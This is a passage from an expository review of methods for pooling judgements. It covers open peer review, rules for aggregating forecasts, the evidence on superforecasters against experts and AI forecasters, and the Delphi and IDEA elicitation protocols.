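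The remaining issues are whether open reviewers would be as good as the ones journals select, and whether they would be independent. Arvan and colleagues concede that their argument fails if journal reviewers are clearly better, unless readers know enough about each reviewer's competence to weight the scores. They doubt that journal reviewers are better, partly because those reviewers agree so little with one another. They also cite a 1982 study that resubmitted twelve published articles to the same psychology journals. Nine got past the editors' initial screening, and the journals rejected eight of those without recognising them.

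This evidence shows that journal reviewers are unreliable, but it doesn't compare them with anyone else. If they are barely better than chance, open reviewers who are only slightly worse could be right less than half the time, and adding more of them would then make the combined judgement worse.

Arvan and colleagues suggest that even a modest rise in the number of reviews, say from three to five, would help. That depends on how much less accurate open reviewers are than journal reviewers. If errors are independent, five open reviewers do better than three journal reviewers unless their individual error variance is more than 1.67 times as large. With a correlation of 0.3 in both groups, the limit falls to 1.21, which corresponds to a typical error only 10% larger. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of open reviewers would do worse if their individual error variance were more than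 1.78 times that of the three journal reviewers. Nobody has measured these quantities for open review, so five open reviewers could do better or worse than three journal reviewers.

The average number of reviews per paper can also mislead. Suppose half of all papers attracted nine open reviews and the other half attracted one. The average would be five reviews, but the average error variance would be 0.56 of a single reviewer's, compared with 0.33 if every paper had three reviews, because neglected papers would lose more accuracy than famous papers would gain. An editor can prevent this by finding three reviewers for an obscure paper. Arvan and colleagues acknowledge that there is only anecdotal evidence of a norm of reading and publicly evaluating new papers, even in mathematics and physics.

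Critics have mostly attacked the assumptions about error. In the blog post *Peer review as a measurement tool*, Debernardi objects that reviewers' errors have structure. Some reviewers are harsh, some dislike a method or a theoretical school, and people choose to review papers that interest them, so more data alone will not remove the errors. A statistical model could correct for general harshness, but Debernardi knows of no convincing way to measure a reviewer's bias about a particular paper.

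Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, describes a model in which adding reviewers can make decisions worse. Established researchers in the model favour work consistent with their own, so the probability of publishing a revolutionary idea tends to zero as the number of reviewers grows. A small panel sometimes accepts such a paper by luck. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of recognising its merit, a panel of three deciding by majority accepts it 35% of the time, and a panel of eleven only 25%. The model does not show how often larger panels do worse in practice. Arvan and colleagues respond to the general worry about conservatism by arguing that journals make it worse when they choose accomplished specialists with views to defend, and that a wider readership would have more varied biases.

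Open reviewers may not judge independently, because they could copy earlier reviews or organise a campaign against a paper. Arvan and colleagues suggest publishing the average score given by endorsed experts alongside the average given by all readers, so that people who see a large gap know to read the paper for themselves. They also propose a trial in one subfield, comparing ratings with later citations and follow-up work. Such a trial would be far more informative than another theorem, although citations would measure influence rather than soundness.

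*Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, a response to a paper by Heesen and Bright, argues that the case for abolishing review before publication leaves out the burden of changing systems and the possibility that such review helps to avoid bias. A more cautious conclusion from the jury theorems would be to keep editors and have each journal pass its reports on to the next journal the paper is submitted to. This would give each decision more judgements without depending on volunteers to notice the paper.

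### Which rule should combine the judgements?

Suppose five reviewers estimate the probability that a finding will replicate as 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. The common rules for combining these estimates give answers from 0.68 to 0.84. The last two columns show the Brier score each answer would get.

| Rule | Combined forecast | Score if it replicates | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
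| Median | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Average of log odds | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Average of log odds, extremised by 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Weighted mean, with extra weight on the reviewer who said 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The mean is a sensible default when the organiser knows nothing about individual reviewers and has no reason to suspect manipulation. It uses all the information in the numbers, but one extreme answer can shift it a lot.

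The median does not depend on how far away the extreme answers are. In the earlier example, changing the third reviewer's score from 8 to 11 moved the mean from 6 to 7 but left the median at 6. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of voters would reject any other estimate as too high or too low. It also resists manipulation as long as fewer than half of the answers are false. However, it discards useful information when the extreme answers come from people who know more. The mean was more accurate in the Plymouth contest, but one contest is not enough to show which method is better in general.

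Averaging log odds gives more weight to forecasts near 0 and 1 than taking the mean does. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a forecast of 0.80 means odds of 4:1, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The step from 0.95 to 0.99 is large on this scale because the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. If the most confident reviewer said 0.99 instead of 0.95, the mean would rise only from 0.71 to 0.72, but the log-odds average would rise from 0.75 to 0.81. This is an advantage when confident forecasters have good reason to be confident and a weakness when they don't. A single forecast of exactly 1 would outweigh all the others, so organisers who use this rule need to cap the forecasts.

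Extremising pushes the combined forecast away from 0.50. The fourth row of the table shows the result of multiplying the average log odds by 1.5 and converting back to a probability. This can make the forecast more confident than most of the group, which makes sense if the members know different things. For example, two reviewers might both start at 0.50 and each arrive at 0.70, one after checking the statistics and the other after checking the materials. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply, from 7:3 to 49:9, and the right answer is 0.84. If both read the same evidence, the right answer is still 0.70, and extremising would make the combined forecast overconfident.

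An example in Tang and Zhang (2026), *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, shows that the direction of the adjustment also matters. Applied to replication, the example has three equally common types of study, A, B and C, with replication rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. One expert cannot tell A from B and the other cannot tell B from C, but both are perfectly calibrated.

| Type of study | First expert | Second expert | Mean | Right answer |
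|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

In all three cases the mean is too close to the overall replication rate of 0.43. For type B, pushing the forecast away from 50% would lower it when it should rise. An organiser should therefore extremise away from the usual rate for such events. Using the usual rate instead of 50% makes little difference for social science replications, because about half succeed, but it matters a great deal in a funding competition where one proposal in ten succeeds.

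Weighting by past accuracy is the best rule when good records exist. If judges' errors are independent and unbiased, each judge's ideal weight is proportional to 1 divided by their error variance. For three judges with error variances of 1, 4 and 4, the plain mean has an error variance of 1, no better than the best judge alone. Weights of two thirds, one sixth and one sixth reduce it to 0.67. Under these conditions, even a poor judge improves the estimate if their weight is small enough.

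Finding the weights is difficult. Tournament organisers can use people's scores on hundreds of questions to decide who deserves extra weight, and they identify superforecasters the same way. A journal editor usually has no such record, and weights based on only a few past questions can be worse than equal weights because they partly reflect luck. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) studied panels in which chairs assign the weights, and point out that chairs may be unable to tell which reviewers are competent. In many of their simulations, adding reviewers helped more than adding chairs.

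### Two contests with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 compared combined forecasts with the best individual and seem to contradict each other.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde asked language models and people to rank 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, by how much money they would raise. All the forecasts were made before the campaigns ended. The human forecasters were 346 managers, whose paired comparisons were combined into one ranking, and three investors with business-school training. The researchers measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

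| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Best pair of models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini) | 0.77 |
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Top three models combined | 0.69 |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |

Only one pair beat the best model, and not by a statistically significant margin. Larger groups did worse as they included weaker forecasters. A likely reason the top three fell short is that two of them were GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Most GPT-5 variants gave very similar rankings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, so in an equal vote the pair could outweigh Gemini without adding much independent information.

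The crowd of managers did much better when judged only on its top picks. Its five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's favourites. The managers seem to have made most of their mistakes on mediocre projects. A funder who can support only a few proposals might care more about how the top picks do, but with 30 projects and a handful of huge successes, one or two lucky picks could explain the managers' result.

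Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, got a more encouraging result with 70 language-model forecasters. They formed 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared yes-or-no questions, and identified the most accurate model in each group. They then combined pairs of the weaker models, learning the weights on half of the questions and testing them on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the best model.

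That headline figure is generous, because it counts a group as a success if any pair did well on the test questions, and someone choosing a pair in advance might not pick that one. With learned weights, 28% of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the best model, but only 6% did with a plain mean. Adding a third model raised the number of successful groups from 11 to 12, but it was 11 again with four or five models.

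The learned weights favoured the better model and also lowered the forecasts. They did not have to add up to 1, and in a follow-up test with more shared questions, the weights of the best pairs added up to between 0.66 and 0.79. Lowering the forecasts helps if models predict "yes" too readily. Peng and colleagues found that similar adjustments to single weak models did not generally explain the gains. However, the strongest model received no such adjustment in the main comparison, which gave the pairs an advantage.

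So the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both studies, combining with equal weights rarely beat the best model. Peng and colleagues did better mainly because they had hundreds of past questions in each group from which to learn how far to trust each model and how to correct its forecasts. Csaszar and colleagues weighted everyone equally and had only 30 outcomes, too few to learn reliable weights.

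Both studies also identified the best forecaster after seeing the results, which a funder cannot do. Before the Kickstarter campaigns closed, nothing obvious distinguished the investor who went on to score 0.45 from the one who scored 0.04. Past performance offers some guidance, since the models' accuracy rankings on a second set of 26 projects correlated at about 0.54 with their rankings on the first. Csaszar and colleagues therefore have a reasonable case for relying on the best model when such a record exists. Without one, averaging is safer because it avoids relying entirely on a judge who may turn out to be poor.

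## Do the best tournament forecasters judge better than subject experts?

Forecasting tournaments produce the long track records that editors and funders usually lack. Some people without special knowledge of a subject have become famous for their accuracy as "superforecasters", the top scorers in past tournaments. The evidence that they beat subject experts is much weaker than is often claimed.

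### How a tournament works

Organisers write questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date. One question from 2011 asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or confidence vote, or otherwise leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Forecasters enter a probability and can change it until the question closes. The organisers calculate a Brier score for each day and average it over days and questions. Someone who said 60% for the first 40 days of a 100-day question and 90% for the rest would score 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.07 if the event happened on the last day.

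*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out a flaw in this daily averaging. If an event can end a question early, the rule is no longer proper and rewards people for exaggerating the event's probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that a minister will resign tomorrow and no chance of a resignation in the 99 days after that. The first day's forecast determines the whole score if the minister resigns, but only a hundredth of it otherwise. The forecaster would get the best expected score by saying 92% on the first day, though real questions are rarely this extreme.

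Good forecasters can also do badly on any one question. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a question about whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone.

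### Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, summarises the 2005 book that reported the results. The specialists typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, yet they barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes the same probability. They did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, a finding that people who cite the book tend to leave out.

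*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds that the study was not designed to bring out anyone's best performance. The specialists had no public contest to win, and Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation. The study also had no group of proven forecasters to compare them with.

IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research, then sponsored a forecasting contest from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams recruited their own forecasters and competed for the lowest Brier score on the same set of more than 500 questions. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year.

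The project also randomly assigned its volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, to about 45 minutes of training or none, and to working alone, working in a team or trading in a prediction market. The most effective training taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, to average any estimates they could find, and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the organisers put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, into five elite teams.

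The table groups second-year Brier scores by when people made their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
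| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

At the start, untrained people working alone scored only slightly better than 0.25, the score for a constant forecast of 50%. Superforecasters were well ahead from the first week. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, but frequent updating can hardly explain a lead that existed before much news had arrived. Luck can't explain it either, because lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, and superforecasters didn't. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, call them partly discovered and partly created. The study's design can't separate the effects of selection and teamwork, since every superforecaster was both selected for skill and placed in an elite team.

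The project's best aggregate beat the plain average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and the other university teams by 40%. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10% each to better recruitment, training, and teams or markets, and 35% to the aggregation formula, which extremised the pooled forecast (moved it closer to 0% or 100%). These percentages have different baselines and cannot be added together, but the formula clearly made the largest difference.

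Researchers dispute the effects of teams and training. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the first two years with a statistical model of forecasters' underlying ability. After the model controlled for other variables, the effects shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Such controls can remove part of a real effect from the estimate if training or teamwork changed the variables. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that teams beat individuals in all four years.

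### Did superforecasters beat the experts?

The most famous claim is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to classified information. technicalities and colleagues traced it to a study that compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market for analysts. The project's winning method pooled forecasts from both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and extremised the result. The researchers chose this method after seeing how about twenty performed, although several others did nearly as well.

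The project's forecasters and the analysts were about equally accurate when both used a prediction market, and a plain average of the project's forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. The 30% gap therefore mostly reflects a better way of combining forecasts. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

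The analysts also may not have been experts on the questions they answered. For example, a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been trading on the price of the rouble. But *Too soon to tell (2019)* points out that the analysts in this market had volunteered and received feedback on their accuracy, so they may have been better forecasters than their colleagues.

Another study compared the analysts' market with written intelligence reports. Reports often use words such as "likely", so the researchers asked readers to convert these words into probabilities. The reports' average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader, and readers who were better forecasters produced better scores. The scores therefore depended on the readers' skill as well as that of the experts who wrote the reports.

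Fairer comparisons show little difference. In the study that technicalities and colleagues consider the best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Technicalities and colleagues found only one study comparing a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. That study was unpublished, so the safest conclusion is that nobody has shown a large gap in either direction.

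### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a later tournament, held in 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute gave 80 superforecasters and 89 experts the same questions and asked them to persuade each other. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

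The two groups disagreed most strikingly about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction, according to Economist figures quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with even more extreme views. One camp put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

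By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

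The two groups were equally accurate overall but made opposite errors. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
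| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because they all reflect language models improving faster than almost anyone expected.

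The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction risk. But they weaken the argument for trusting superforecasters' lower estimates more because of their better track record, which did not carry over to AI.

### Predicting the results of experiments

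Research funders might care more about whether people can predict what a study will find. DellaVigna and Pope tested this in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). They gave online workers a tedious task, alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes, and used a different way of motivating them in each treatment, such as different payments or social comparisons. They then showed 208 academic experts the results of three treatments and asked them to predict the other 15.

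The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Academic rank, citations and field were unrelated to accuracy. As a group, the experts predicted the amount of effort better than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. A funder choosing between proposals mostly needs a ranking, so the experts' advantage might matter less there. The experts also shared some errors, and a sizeable minority wrongly expected a very small payment to reduce effort.

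Pooled evidence from many studies gives a similar picture. In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 100 projects from a website where researchers collect predictions before their results are known. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, while expertise in a study's particular field did not help. More confident forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. Some people did well across many studies, which suggests that an organiser could identify good judges of research by keeping records. (Forecasts of whether published findings replicate are a separate test.)

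### Can written reasons replace a track record?

Reviewers and grant panellists usually explain their scores, so an organiser without track records might try to judge the explanations instead. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested this on 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project's forecasters. They had a language model rate each one for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics on past events or oversimplifying a complex situation, then used a statistical model to combine the ratings into a single score.

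The score had a correlation of only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, but its average over a person's explanations in a season had a correlation of 0.51 with that person's accuracy. Luck explains part of the difference. A sensible 10% forecast looks bad whenever the event happens, but such luck tends to cancel out over many questions.

For single forecasts, the score was a much better indicator of poor work than of excellent work. Accuracy rose sharply across the bottom third of scores and was nearly flat above it.

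To test whether this could improve an aggregate, Karvetski and colleagues took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept only the best 20 or 10 by various measures. The aggregate improved most clearly when they selected people by past accuracy or average explanation score. Selecting single forecasts by the quality of their explanations hardly helped, especially when the aggregate was a median, which a few bad forecasts barely move. Past accuracy still best predicted a person's future accuracy, with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the explanation score. The 0.70 may partly reflect steady effort, because the accuracy measure also depended on how many questions people answered.

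In a smaller sample, human readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the language model's score. The readers preferred longer explanations, although length was essentially unrelated to forecast accuracy. An editor who trusts the longest review may be making the same mistake. Karvetski and colleagues found similar results for the automated score in a second forecasting study, but did not test it on peer reviews.

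### AI against the best humans

In October 2025, superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best language model on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026, several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The best of these systems, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

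Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute also says that its statistical adjustment for the gap becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

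Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the scores in August and found that no forecaster reliably beat the market price it was given, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. For both people and AI systems, a high rank on market questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement.

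Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, citing the Metaculus Cup as well as ForecastBench. The practical gain for a funder may be lower cost. Alexander tried one such system in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), and it took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Its answer of 7% was close to those of another AI system and a human superforecaster, though nobody will know for years whether any of them is right.

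### Questions without a track record

Good performance on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Funders need answers to conditional questions because they want to compare what will happen if they support a project with what will happen if they don't. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Newer systems may be better, but the institute was still preparing a fuller test in November 2026.

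Even an accurate conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. If projects with a certain grant succeed more often, the funder may have picked projects that would have succeeded anyway. The institute is using a computer strategy game to measure how well AI handles this problem, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

Forecasts about AI itself have a poor record. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, that year, but AI did solve one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that no forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) have resolved, so nobody's calibration on them can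 be checked.

Some long-range forecasts on other subjects are now old enough to score. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined 5-, 10- and 25-year predictions made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Subject knowledge can therefore improve long-range forecasts, though a funder would have trouble knowing in advance where it will help.

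## How does the Delphi method work, and does discussion improve judgement?

An organiser who has no track records for identifying the best judges can instead try to improve everyone's judgement by letting people share what they know. They can do this in a meeting, but people in meetings also defer to others, show off and wander from the subject. The Delphi method tries to keep the exchange of information while removing the social pressure.

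Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US institute that advised the Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. For the first exercise, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to do irreparable damage to the United States. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave their aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. The experts did move closer to a consensus, with the highest estimate falling from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the final range contained the right number.

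### A Delphi exercise, round by round

The original Delphi method starts with an open-ended round in which panellists name the issues they think matter. A facilitator then turns these into numerical questions. Most experiments skip this step, and Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, warn that panellists may then face questions they find incomplete or irrelevant.

Each panellist answers the questions privately, and nobody learns who gave which answer. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains that this should keep the most talkative person from having a large influence on the result, as happens in face-to-face groups. How much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. Anonymity also keeps panellists from judging an idea by its author's status.

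The facilitator then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. This controlled feedback should cut out what Dalkey calls noise, which is talk that serves the interests of individuals or the group and does little to solve the problem. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the facilitator invites panellists whose answers lie outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them.

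Panellists revise their answers in private, so they can change their minds without losing face. The facilitator stops when the answers no longer change much between rounds. Panellists may still disagree at that point, but Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to add rounds to force a consensus. They generally recommend three rounds, though the evidence is thin. One study found that accuracy rose until the fourth round, while another found that it fell after the third. Panellists also tend to drop out as the rounds continue. The group's answer is the mean or median of the final estimates. Nobody has to endorse it, which should reduce the pressure to conform.

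Dalkey points out that when panellists revise their estimates, the median can change only if somebody crosses it. Suppose five reviewers put the chance that a finding will replicate at 30%, 40%, 55%, 60% and 80%. If everyone then moves halfway towards the median of 55%, the range shrinks from 50 points to 25 but the median stays the same, so the panel looks surer without having learned anything. If instead the reviewer who said 60% learns from a colleague's comment that the study had 40 participants, not 400, and drops to 35%, the median falls to 40%.

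### Comparisons with meetings and averages

Dalkey's report describes experiments that RAND ran in 1968, mostly with university students. Participants estimated numbers they did not know, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. The improvements were mostly small.

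Two of the experiments tested discussion. In one, two groups of five answered 20 questions, half by questionnaire and half in a meeting. The questionnaire gave the better answer 13 times and the meeting 7 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other, 23 people made estimates, saw the group's median and quartiles, revised, and then talked in groups of two or three before revising again. The feedback improved the median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4, while the discussion improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8.

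In their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted the results of all the studies they could find.

| Delphi groups compared with | Delphi more accurate | Delphi less accurate | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meetings | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |
| Averages of people who did not interact | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |

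The evidence in the second row is weaker than it looks, because only five of the twelve favourable studies found a statistically significant improvement, and two of those may have analysed the same data. The other seven found an advantage that was not significant or that appeared only under some conditions. In one of these, Delphi panels got better over the rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would happen.

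Comparing a panel's last answers with its first also cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of thinking again. When researchers added a control group that answered twice without feedback, they found that feedback was useless or even harmful. Rowe and Wright blame the quality of the feedback, which in most experiments consisted of averages without reasons.

Their own 1996 experiment supports this explanation. Some participants saw other people's reasons, some saw only averages and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. But Dalkey had found no benefit from passing on reasons, perhaps because the students estimating the number of telephones in Africa had few relevant facts to share.

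In a related procedure, called "estimate-talk-estimate", panellists make a private estimate, talk, and then make another private estimate. Two studies found this more accurate than Delphi, one found it less accurate and three found no notable difference. Making private estimates before and after the exchange therefore seems to matter more than whether the exchange is spoken or written.

### Agreement without accuracy

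RAND also published the best-known attack on Delphi, which it developed. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Most of the studies in Rowe and Wright's count came later, so the method now has more evidence behind it. The worry that Delphi produces agreement without accuracy is harder to answer, because Dalkey's own data support that worry.

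When Dalkey's students revised their estimates, they moved strongly towards the group's median and only weakly towards the truth. In the first round, a narrow spread of answers was a rough sign of a small error. After feedback the answers were closer together, but for a given spread the error was typically larger than in the first round. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. A funder can therefore judge how sure a panel really is better from its first estimates, made before anyone has seen the others' answers.

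Convergence can still help, even if the students who change their answers have learned nothing about the question. Students who kept their first answers were usually more accurate than those who changed them, so when the less accurate students moved towards the middle, the group's average shifted towards the answers of those who kept theirs. Dalkey found that this accounts for only part of the improvement.

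### The IDEA protocol

The repliCATS project, which forecasts whether published findings will replicate, uses a version of Delphi that allows discussion, called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). The project used it on 4,000 published claims for SCORE, according to the description of the *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset. In an early validation study, 84% of such claims were classified correctly, as Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) report in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS*.

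*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) describes the steps. Participants work in small groups on an online platform, where avatars hide their identities. Each person reads a summary of the claim and its main statistics, with a link to the full paper. They then privately give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the probability that the claim will replicate. They also write down their reasons.

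The order of the three numbers encourages people to consider why the probability might be low and why it might be high before they settle on a figure. Rowe and Wright warn that people who name a central value first tend to stay too close to it and give ranges that are too narrow. The width of the range also shows how unsure a person is, which a single number cannot do.

After everyone has answered, the platform shows members the group's estimates and reasons without names. Members discuss them in a written chat, which they can join at different times. Each person then gives a second set of three numbers, which the others never see. A formula combines these sets into one group forecast. The repliCATS team has calculated results with 38 different formulas.

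### Beginners and experienced judges on COVID-19 preprints

In spring 2020, researchers were posting papers on behaviour during the pandemic faster than journals could review them, and officials were acting on some of the results. Marcoci and colleagues used one claim from each of 100 of these preprints (papers posted online before peer review) as a difficult test of the IDEA protocol. Other teams in the SCORE programme tried to replicate 35 of the claims. Of the 29 replications with enough data to count, 19 succeeded by the usual rule.

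Two groups judged the claims. The 98 experienced participants were mostly graduate students and early-career researchers who had already assessed claims for repliCATS. The 88 beginners were undergraduates at one US university who took part for course credit. On a quiz about statistics and research practice, the experienced participants averaged 11.9 points out of 22 and the beginners 6.6. Neither group specialised in most of the topics. Marcoci and colleagues note that nobody is likely to be an expert on both humour in Italy's lockdown and the severity of COVID-19 among older Mexicans.

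They expected the experienced participants to be more accurate. The table gives the share of claims classified correctly and an accuracy score equal to 1 minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.50.

| | Beginners, before discussion | Beginners, after | Experienced, before discussion | Experienced, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: classified correctly | 68% | 69% | 64% | 61% |
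| Groups: classified correctly | 59% | 66% | 69% | 64% |
| Individuals: accuracy score | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Groups: accuracy score | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The accuracy scores of the two sets did not differ significantly in either round. After discussion, individual beginners classified more claims correctly than experienced individuals, but the difference was barely statistically significant. This is not strong evidence that inexperience helps, because the difference was not significant when the analysis included only the 24 replications that met a stricter standard. Accuracy was also not reliably related to quiz scores or to experience of studying research practices.

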